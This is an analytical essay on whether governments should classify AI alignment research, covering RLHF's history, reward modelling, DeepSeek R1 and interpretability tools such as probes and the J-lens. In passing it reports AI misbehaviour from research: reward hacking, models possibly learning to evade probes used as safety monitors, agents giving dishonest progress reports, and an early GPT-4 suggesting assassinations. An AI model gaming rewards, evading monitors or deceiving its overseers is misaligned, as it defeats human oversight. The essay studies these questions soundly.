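# Whether the dual-use character of AI alignment research justifies classifying it

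## What alignment research is and what classification does

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and to detect when they do not. Companies, universities, charities and government institutes do this work and publish much of it. People in the field call such research "dual-use" because some of its methods also make AI systems more useful to whoever runs them, including armed forces. States keep militarily useful knowledge secret, so a state might have reason to keep alignment methods secret too. Its strongest means of doing so is classification, the formal designation of information as secret, with penalties for disclosing it. Governments have already restricted some AI models, some results of model tests and some of the criteria behind those tests, but there is no public evidence that any government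 has classified an alignment method.

### Alignment and capability

Researchers disagree about what "aligned" means. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts the definitions into three clusters. Under minimal definitions, a system is aligned if it does what a particular person or organisation wants. Maximal definitions require morally good outcomes. Hazard-focused definitions require only that the system avoid certain dangerous failures, such as deceiving people or seeking power. The paper uses a minimal definition, in which alignment is the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended.

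The argument for classifying alignment research rests on the minimal definition of alignment. A system aligned in this sense serves whoever directs it, which a general can want as much as a software company does. A system aligned in the maximal sense might refuse an immoral order, which makes its military value much harder to state. Guest and colleagues call the danger of minimal alignment the "bad principal problem": if the party a system is aligned to wants to do harm, better alignment helps that party do it.

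Developers and users usually, but not always, want the same thing from a system. An early version of GPT-4 was well aligned with its user but badly aligned with its developer, OpenAI, which had trained it to be as helpful as possible to users but had not yet trained it to avoid harm. A tester who posed as an opponent of AI reported that this version suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them.

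Alignment research in the wide sense takes in four main kinds of work:

- Training from feedback, chiefly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's ratings of a model's outputs to push the model towards what they prefer, and according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) all of the leading laboratories rely on it.
- Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to explain, predict or change its behaviour.
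- Evaluation means structured testing of what a model can do or tends to do.
- Monitoring means watching a system once it is running, so that operators can step in when it misbehaves.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment more narrowly, as creating or modifying a system so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. It puts monitoring and intervention under "control". Guest and colleagues count interpretability and evaluation as alignment work even though neither makes a system more aligned by itself, because both can stop people from building or releasing a misaligned one. The broader definition suits a discussion of secrecy best, since a government could try to classify any of the four.

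Capability research aims to increase what an AI system can do at its best. Guest and colleagues call one system more capable than another if it performs better at some set of tasks, or equally well on average over a wider set. Casper and Mindermann write that safety research aims to make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". But the two kinds of research use much the same computing power and expertise, and reasonable people disagree about which one a given project mainly serves. Researchers have published separate work on measuring the boundary.

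Much of the overlap comes from the gap between what a system can do and what its operator can reliably get it to do. For example, a model might be able to find flaws in software but drift off the task half the time, or report success when it has failed. The part of a system's capability that its operator can rely on is its usable capability, and alignment work can increase it even without teaching the model anything new. Guest and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that a company builds for its own staff, which becomes both more aligned and more useful if it answers more as the company wants. Charlie Steiner, in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, goes further and writes that "alignment is a type of capability", since a very clever AI that does not do what its owner wants is useless to the owner. Steiner makes an exception for abstract work on what it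 would mean for an AI to share human values, which has fewer outside customers.

### Three meanings of "dual-use"

The word "dual-use" has at least three meanings in this debate, and Steiner complains that people usually mash them together.

In its oldest sense, "dual-use" describes technology with both civilian and military uses. Nuclear technology, for example, can produce electricity or bombs, and the same artefact or technique serves either purpose with little alteration. Calling something dual-use in this sense describes the thing itself, so it requires no theory about who else is doing research or what they will do next.

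Within AI safety, "dual-use" more often describes a finding that advances both safety and capability. Guest and colleagues use it for results that could both reduce large-scale risks and speed progress towards potentially dangerous capabilities. One of their examples is "AI safety via debate", a safety technique that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 to help AI systems learn complex human goals. Irving's team also reported that debate could make image classification more accurate. Nothing in this example is military, so a result can be dual-use in this sense without being of special interest to an army.

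Steiner's own definition depends on what a piece of research leads to. He imagines a game played on a map of technologies, in which each technology becomes quicker to unlock once its prerequisites are in place. At the far end are several designs for superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human level, some beneficial and some disastrous. As soon as anyone unlocks a design, the hastiest researchers start to build it. The aim is for humanity to reach a beneficial design before a disastrous one, but some of the other players want knowledge for its own sake, some want profit, and some want to reach the nearest superintelligence, whatever it turns out to be.

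In this game, a technology is good if getting it for free would improve the chances of winning, given the state of play and how the other players behave, and bad if it would worsen them. Dual-use research is research that yields an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies. One example is work on robustness, the ability of a system to cope with unusual inputs. An alignment researcher may need it as one part of a larger safety plan, while someone else may use the same result to make systems perform well in new domains and ignore the rest of the plan.

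Whether research is dual-use in Steiner's sense therefore depends on more than the research itself. It also depends on who else is working, what they want and what they already have, so the answer can change from one year to the next. This definition fits the strategic question better than the civil-military one, but it is far harder to apply. An official can read a paper and say whether an army could use the method, but predicting which technologies the method will bring closer over ten years is mostly guesswork. Steiner himself offers the idea as a guide to the imagination, not a complete test.

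The usual case for secrecy conflates two of these meanings. Its proponents cite evidence that an alignment method improves AI systems (dual use in the safety-capability sense) and conclude that the method is a military asset (dual use in the civil-military sense). That inference may well be sound for some methods, but it still needs an argument.

### What classification does

When a government classifies information, it forbids the people who hold it from sharing it with anyone who lacks authorised access. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes how such rules typically set who may classify information, what levels exist, who may have access and how the secrecy ends. The American system is the most relevant example because many of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time, are American.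 Its rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), and the office that oversees the system was still issuing notices under that order in August 2026 (ISOO, 2026).

An official with the power to classify may mark information at one of three levels: Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. National security here means national defence or foreign relations. At every level the official must be able to identify or describe the damage, so a general sense that a subject is sensitive is not enough. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify must leave the information unclassified, and one who is unsure which of two levels applies must choose the lower. To classify an alignment method, the official would have to say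 what the method would let a foreign power do that it could not do otherwise.

To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance (a finding of eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", which is a determination within the executive branch that the person requires that specific information to perform or assist in an authorised government task. Scientific curiosity does not meet that standard. Wanting to check another researcher's experiment does not meet it either, unless the government has assigned the person to do so.

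Under these rules, the official who classifies information sets a date or event for its release. If no earlier date is suitable, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. A few categories, such as key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, can stay secret longer. Even ten years is a long time in AI, since ChatGPT was released only in November 2022. Officials, contractors and grant-holders who disclose classified information risk reprimand, dismissal or loss of access, and may also face criminal penalties. The Congressional Research Service reports that the system cost $8.8 billion in the 2009 financial year, excluding the intelligence agencies' share.

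The government has begun to apply classification to the testing of AI models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the models' advanced cyber capabilities. The order does not cover the methods developers use to make models do what they intend.

Export control is a separate and usually milder tool. It requires a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or to share them with foreign nationals. A company can still use a controlled method and discuss it with citizens at home who have no clearance. Classification also keeps the work from people at home without clearance, including most of the university researchers who might find a flaw in it.

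A company's own secrecy differs from both because it is voluntary. The company binds its employees by contract, decides whom to tell, and can publish if its interests change. Its motive is usually commercial. In Steiner's game, not publishing mainly helps a player who is already ahead and does not want competitors to catch up. He thinks organisations from Anthropic to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, have expected too much from unpublished work, because "hoarded secrets drop in value rapidly". This is one writer's judgment, and he expects others to disagree. If he is right, a state's secrets also lose value quickly, and a state cannot declassify a method as easily as a company can publish one.

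### The argument for classifying

Written out in full, the dual-use argument for classifying an alignment method has four premises:

1. The method raises usable capability, so that an operator who has it can reliably get more out of an AI system than one who does not.
2. A rival lacks the method.
3. Withholding the method hurts the rival more than it hurts the country that withholds it.
4. The research survives being secret: the method goes on working and improving when only a few people may see it.

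If all four hold, the government keeps a military advantage by classifying the method, and keeps it at an acceptable price.

The argument needs every premise. A rival gains nothing from a method that doesn't add to usable capability, however valuable the method is for safety. If the rival already has the method or will soon work it out, classification hides it only from the country's own researchers and allies. The second premise therefore has to hold for as long as the secrecy is meant to last.

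A comparison of harms must include those to the withholding country as well as those to its rival. Companies and laboratories in the withholding country that lack clearance cannot use the method. The country may also suffer from accidents with the rival's AI systems if those systems are less safe without the method. Casper and Mindermann argue that certain safety advances give little competitive edge while serving a common interest, and they compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. The third premise fails for any method that fits this description. Secrecy may also leave the government guarding a method that no longer works on the newest models, because too few people test it or correct its errors.

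The premises also have to hold for the same method at the same time. Evidence that RLHF made chatbots more useful does not show that a rival lacks some new interpretability technique. Alignment research is too broad to judge as a whole, so a government that accepted the argument would have to make it again for each method it wanted to classify.

An argument that depends on four premises can be weak even if each premise is likely. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 24 per cent.

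## How learning from human feedback became a way to build capability

The case for secrecy starts from the premise that an alignment method raises usable capability, and the evidence for this is strongest for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers developed RLHF partly because they worried that AI systems would pursue goals nobody intended. Within a few years it was a standard step in building commercial chatbots, and some of its techniques were used to build the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

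### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a language model that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The model has absorbed a lot of information, but it only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers usually first train it to imitate good answers that people have written, which is called supervised fine-tuning. RLHF then adds three steps.

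First, the model produces several answers to the same prompt and a person ranks them. People can often recognise a good answer they could not have written or defined in a formula. This helps with safety, because raters can mark down a misleading or abusive answer without defining either word. It helps with usefulness in the same way, since "helpful" is just as hard to define.

In the second step, developers train a separate reward model to predict the comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a single number, r, and the gap between two numbers sets the probability that people will prefer one answer to the other:

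P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model scores answer a at 2 and answer b at 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose a over b 73 per cent of the time. If the rater chooses a, the training loss is −ln(0.73), or 0.31. If the rater chooses b, the loss is −ln(0.27), or 1.31, and training changes the two scores by more. Adding five points to every score would not affect the predictions or the loss, because only the gaps matter, as with Elo ratings in chess.

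The reward model then scores answers in place of the raters, so developers can evaluate far more answers than people could read, which makes the procedure affordable. The reward model also extends the raters' judgment, along with its own mistakes, to prompts the raters never saw.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this goes wrong. In experiments that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes, summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to what people actually preferred. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective:

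maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model it started from, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become and averages it over the new model's own answers. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. If β = 0.02 and each token in a 200-token answer becomes 1.28 times as likely as before, the logarithm is about 0.25 per token, or 50 for the whole answer, so the penalty is 0.02 × 50 = 1. The change then improves the objective only if it raises the reward by more than one point.

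The penalty benefits both safety and usefulness because it discourages nonsense that happens to score well and preserves what the model already knew. But it does not repair a faulty reward model. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the penalty affected true quality in much the same way as stopping training early.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind first showed that learning from human feedback could work with modern neural networks. They gave both a capability reason and a safety reason for the work. Reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly where the goal was easy to specify, so a way to convey vaguer goals would make it useful for many more tasks. It would also address the worry that AI systems might pursue objectives that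 differ from human values.

The experiments used simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and said which clip in each pair they preferred. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained directly on the true score. Results on the Atari games were more mixed, with 5,500 comparisons per game. Although nobody had a formula for a good backflip, the researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

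The feedback has to continue during training, as one failure showed. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

Christiano and colleagues cited work from as early as 2011 on learning from human ratings or rankings, and described their own contribution as scaling up that approach.

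Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, then among the largest language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine outputs. The team used about 13,000 prompts for the imitation stage, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, where it set β to 0.02. It then asked raters to compare models on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training.

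Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. In tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

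The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues, an alignment team, gave a commercial reason for doing alignment. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

The small model's best performance was still below GPT-3's. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT got 55 per cent right without examples, and the large GPT-3 got 78 per cent. RLHF had raised usable capability, meaning that customers could get more out of a weaker model because it did what they asked. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short comment from soon after the release, overlooks this difference when it refers to "equal performance" with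 a hundredth of the parameters, but it is right to advise "purely capabilities focused folks" to take an interest.

RLHF also made the models worse at some things. The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter models scored when given no worked examples. Higher is better on every test.

| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | RLHF | RLHF with original training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage, some unanswerable) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
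| DROP (questions that need reasoning over a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (per cent correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The imitation stage caused most of the loss on DROP, while reinforcement learning caused most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in during reinforcement learning recovered much of the lost performance, though not on DROP. Raising β to a hundred times its normal value on the smallest model did not fix the problem. The researchers called these losses an alignment tax, which was modest for a product whose customers mostly wanted it to write text and suggest ideas.

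The team had also put helpfulness first when training InstructGPT, and in most cases the model followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. In one example the researchers selected, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 produced a string of similar questions, while InstructGPT offered tips such as switching bar codes and befriending an employee. This is a small-scale case of the bad principal problem, because the training that made the model useful to honest customers also made it useful to a thief.

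### From preferences to checkable answers

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers looked for other sources of reward. The simplest change, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is to replace the human rater with an AI model and keep the rest of the procedure the same. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats human and AI feedback as two ways of training the same kind of reward model. Whether the change helps safety depends on the AI rater, because the trained model will take on the rater's blind spots as well as its standards.

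Another change was to reward the reasoning as well as the answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, compared two kinds of reward model for mathematics. One learned only from whether a solution reached the right final answer (outcome supervision). The other learned from about 800,000 human labels, on 75,000 solutions, that marked each step as correct, incorrect or unclear (process supervision). A model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked one. The process-supervised model picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of problems in a sample from MATH, a hard benchmark, clearly beating the outcome-supervised model.

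The two large reward models had been trained on different data, so comparing them was not quite fair. The team therefore ran a second experiment, in which its best reward model replaced the human labellers and supervised smaller models trained on the same solutions. Process supervision again did better, in an experiment that would have been too expensive without AI feedback.

Lightman and colleagues saw a safety benefit in process supervision, which rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse. A model rewarded only for outcomes often reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. Because process supervision also performed better, they described its alignment tax as negative. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists the same result among ways to raise capability and puts the gain at about 8 per cent. Both descriptions are accurate, so an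 official deciding whether the paper was alignment or capability research would have had good grounds for either answer.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then took a different route with R1, the best-known reasoning model with a published training method, which it released in January 2025. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the company first trained a version called R1-Zero directly from a base model, without any imitation stage. Fixed rules rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required place. Its performance rose throughout training, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, though nobody had demonstrated these behaviors to it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own account, attributes the model's long chains of reasoning to reinforcement learning on outcomes.

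DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models at this stage. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company found that in large-scale training the language model could learn to exploit flaws in their scoring, a problem called reward hacking. It dropped process supervision for the same reason, and also because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning or to judge whether a given step is right.

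DeepSeek returned to RLHF in the last stage of training the final R1 model, to make it pleasant and safe to use after other methods had built its reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose current version covers R1, describes four stages: imitation of selected examples, reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, further fine-tuning, and another round of reinforcement learning that adds a preference-based reward model for helpfulness and safety.

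Alignment research therefore contributed less to reasoning models than a direct descent from RLHF would suggest. Reasoning models inherited from RLHF the general practice of having a trained language model write answers, scoring them, and reinforcing the good ones. OpenAI's alignment researchers did much to show that this works on large models. Researchers such as Jan Leike, an author of the 2017 paper, the InstructGPT paper and *Let's Verify Step by Step*, carried the practice over. The warning about reward hacking also came from RLHF research, where the Pong failure and the spoiled summaries were early cases.

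The reward did not come from RLHF. RLHF exists because many tasks have no score that a computer can check. Mathematics and programming tasks often have one, and reinforcement learning on a known score is older than RLHF. Some parts of RLHF also came from elsewhere. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) traces the penalty for diverging from the starting model to work that Jaques and colleagues did in 2019, outside OpenAI's alignment programme. DeepSeek developed its own training algorithm, GRPO, and *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists later refinements to it, including changes to that penalty.

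Process supervision, which had the clearest safety rationale of these methods, was not essential for building capability either. Later teams found ways to generate step-by-step labels automatically, as *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) reports, but the theoretical case for needing them weakened. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from steps. If developers can get the capability from outcomes alone, they have less commercial reason to use process supervision for its safety benefit.

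### The dispute over publishing RLHF

Some people in AI safety think the field's researchers should never have developed RLHF in the open. Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, responded in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that RLHF had mattered little to AI companies' profits until then, because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could close much of the remaining gap. He also argued that others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. In his view, RLHF mainly made systems more useful, which hastens dangerous capabilities only indirectly.

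He also thought that if researchers had held back RLHF, people would have underestimated what language models could do, and progress would have come more abruptly once they found out. More ambitious alignment schemes, such as the debate technique, need the same components, so somebody had to get the basic version working first. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

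A critic replied that this made little sense so soon after ChatGPT. He said RLHF was nearly the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also did not accept that RLHF was inevitable, because the only other lab to have built the infrastructure for it was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

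Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to its being a chatbot that anyone could use, to an underlying model much better than GPT-3, and to the public not having noticed the progress in between. He thought training on good examples of dialogue would have had much the same effect as learning from human feedback. The two then found that they disagreed less than it had seemed, though neither had a way to test the figures they gave. Christiano could accept $10 billion as a small part of a total that the critic put at $200–500 billion. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks; the critic guessed eight to sixteen, and worried more about the number of companies that had joined the race.

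Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well is the easiest to check, and it does not look strong. Raters in the InstructGPT study had already preferred the full RLHF model to the 175-billion-parameter imitation-only model 73 per cent of the time. Raters' preferences don't measure revenue, and better examples might have narrowed the gap. But the gap was large for two versions of the same model, and reinforcement learning later drew out reasoning in R1-Zero that nobody had supplied as examples to imitate.

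The claim that RLHF would have come anyway is better supported. The idea had been published by 2011, DeepMind researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper, and outsiders could see the commercial appeal as soon as InstructGPT appeared. Simpler substitutes followed, and *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several, including Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. This evidence isn't proof, because everyone who built the substitutes had already seen RLHF succeed, but it suggests that a capable laboratory with a reason to look would have found something similar within a few years. It doesn't show whether the delay would have been three months or three years.

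Classifying RLHF in 2017 would have gained a government that same delay. If Christiano is right, secrecy would have given it a short lead in exchange for a classification that by default lasts ten years. If his critic is right, the lead would have been longer, but RLHF raised capability largely through commercial products, and the companies best placed to sell them were American. Those companies would also have lost the method unless the government had cleared them to use it and found a way to let them sell the results. Classifying RLHF today would gain nothing, because DeepSeek has already used preference rewards in one of its own models and published the method.

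## What interpretability adds to capability

Interpretability has contributed much less to model capability than RLHF has, although alignment researchers have worried about this effect since at least 2023. A few findings about how models work have influenced later designs, and in 2026 a company used a model's internal states to train it to make fewer false claims. A state would probably care more about what interpretability can reveal, such as behaviour somebody has hidden in a model.

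### How the tools work

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer until it can predict the next token. All the main interpretability tools read or change these activations.

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is false. To build one, researchers label activations from many true and false statements and fit a formula that separates the two groups. Probes take little compute, but they can only detect a property that somebody has thought to label. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) points out that a probe may also pick up information that the model holds but does not use.

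Steering changes the activations while the model is running. Suppose activations had only three numbers (real ones have thousands). Over many false statements they average (3, 1, 4), and over many true ones (1, 2, 2). The difference, v = (2, −1, 2), is a direction that points from true towards false. A simple probe multiplies each number in a new activation h by the matching number in v, adds up the results, and subtracts the value halfway between the two groups, which is 8.5:

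score = v · h − 8.5

If h = (3, 2, 3), the score is 10 − 8.5 = 1.5. The function σ converts the score into the probe's estimated probability that the statement is false, here σ(1.5) = 0.82, or 82 per cent. Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. With α = −0.5, the activation becomes (2, 2.5, 2), the score drops to −3, and the estimate falls to 5 per cent.

Steering, or altering a model's internal activations as it runs, can change how the model uses what it has learned, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. For example, if a model relies on an internal direction that represents whether a statement is true, steering along that direction may make it continue writing as though a false statement were true.

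Probes need someone to choose the property in advance, and sparse autoencoders do not. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. A typical training objective is:

minimise: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the entries in f)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation, f is the long list of non-negative entries, and λ sets the penalty for using too many of them. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to represent one recognisable pattern, called a feature, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers then have to work out what each feature means, usually by reading the text that activates it most.

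Circuit tracing links features to explain a single answer. Researchers run the model on a prompt, note which features are active, and estimate how much each contributed to later features and to the output. They then drop the weak links, which leaves a diagram called an attribution graph. For a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the graph might run from "web" through "spider" to "eight". Researchers can check the graph by suppressing the "spider" feature and seeing whether the answer changes.

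### Probes as a training signal

The clearest recent gain comes from probes. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used them to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model that anyone can download. The team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so they are reporting on their own company's method.

The team had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check the claims in Gemma's long answers with web search, then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. When the probes flag a claim, Gemma keeps, retracts or corrects it, and two more probes score its retractions and corrections. Those scores guide reinforcement learning, so the probes do the job that a reward model does in RLHF.

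The finished system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original Gemma model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from Gemma making fewer false claims before any correction, and 13 came from the corrections. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while Gemma was still writing, which reduced false claims in the rest of the answer. Much of the benefit came from monitoring, since even the original Gemma made roughly 31 per cent fewer false claims with the same probes and inserted corrections.

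Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. Gemma's score rose from 72.3 to 73.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fell from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The method raised usable capability without teaching the model much.

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing the probe rewards for most of the training, and estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. The probes also judged Gemma's corrections better than Gemma did. When the team generated 256 candidate corrections for each false claim, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher if the probes chose among them than if Gemma graded them in words. Gemma's activations therefore held information about its mistakes that was missing from its written judgments. Other researchers have trained probes to predict whether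 a model's next answer will be correct, according to *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026). An operator could use such a probe to decide which answers to trust.

One reason for caution is that the team used Gemini both to label the training data and to measure the final result, although they also audited its labels by hand. Another is that the probes caught only 56 per cent of the false claims. Training against a probe can also teach a model to evade the probe, which would make it useless as a safety monitor. The team tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They saw no sign of evasion, but accept that it might appear with longer training.

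### Weaker results from steering and sparse autoencoders

Steering has been less reliable. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a model's internal representation of one concept with that of another, such as France with China, and checked whether the model then gave China's capital, language and continent. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. This is good evidence about how the model works, but an operator who wants an answer about China can get it by asking. AxBench, a 2025 Stanford test of steering methods, found that ordinary prompting beat every steering method tested.

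Sparse autoencoders did poorly in AxBench too. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results from using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Simple probes worked better on unfamiliar prompts than classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, and the team then moved effort away from sparse autoencoders.

This is not very surprising, because a probe is trained directly on the relevant property, while a sparse autoencoder has to find it among thousands of others and loses some information on the way. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful when nobody knows what to look for, which is common in audits but rarer in product development. Similarly, circuit tracing can explain an answer in detail, but there is little public evidence that it has led to a more capable model.

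### Findings that influenced later designs

Older work on attention heads, the components that let a model use information from earlier tokens, is more likely to have affected capability. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Professor Okafor" and reaches "Professor" again, an induction head predicts "Okafor".

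Later that year, another group proposed H3, a design that replaces most attention with a mechanism called a state space model. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation that ordinary attention needs, but only slightly more than doubles what H3 needs. H3's designers cited induction heads as an inspiration, as did the group that designed its successor, Hyena. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, confirmed with the researchers behind two such papers that the induction-head work had been a core motivation.

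Interpretability research showed H3's designers that any replacement for attention had to be able to do what induction heads do. The replacement itself came from separate work on state space models. Mamba, a later design that builds on H3, was used in commercial models such as AI21's Jamba in 2024. Interpretability therefore made a real but small contribution to a line of work that reached products.

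The second example is "attention sinks", the tendency of many models to direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post on Stanford's website, sustained study of attention sinks and related oddities has led to "numerous fundamental improvements".

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, report one such improvement. Working mainly at the Chinese company Alibaba, they added a gate that can reduce the output of each attention head. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate raised the MMLU score from 58.8 to 60.8 and the GSM8K score from 52.9 to 55.3. Adding twice as many parameters elsewhere barely changed either score. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and models with the gate scored over 10 points higher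 on a test with texts longer than those they were trained on.

But interpretability did not clearly cause this gain. Qiu and colleagues started from a question about gates, compared more than 30 variants, and used the analysis of attention sinks to help explain why the best one worked. A team with no interest in interpretability could have found the same gate by trial and error. Alibaba later used the gate in its Qwen3-Next models, and Qiu's team released its code, so an American secrecy order on attention-sink research would have come too late.

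### Reading what a model does not say

Gurnee and colleagues published their work in July 2026 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers post their results. They introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. The lens depends on one average for each layer:

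J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

J measures how a small change in the activation h affects the activations in the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts and many positions in each. Multiplying an activation by J estimates its typical effect on the final layer, and the model's own output step converts that estimate into words. Averaging separates the model's general tendency to output certain words from the effect of any one prompt.

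The researchers tested the lens mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the lens's list of words even though the model wrote only the sentence. The J-space, their name for the part of the activations that the lens can read, accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, but the model depends on it for some kinds of reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model still did nearly as well on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on mathematics problems also fell less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep them in the J-space.

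These experiments show how to remove a capability. None of them improved the model's reasoning, though knowing where multi-step reasoning takes place might help a developer diagnose why it fails.

A training method that the researchers tried on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, might offer a more direct route. They interrupted the model mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it only to give reflections based on ethical principles. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions. In tests where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppressing the ethics-related words in the J-space raised the score back to 0.22, so the training worked largely through concepts the lens could read.

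Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a general-purpose way to shape a model's internal thoughts. In principle, a developer could use it to train reflections about checking a calculation or considering an opponent's reply, and similar earlier work has used reasoning text to improve task performance. But Gurnee and colleagues tested only honesty and deception, so any capability gain from their method is still a guess.

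### What a state would want from it

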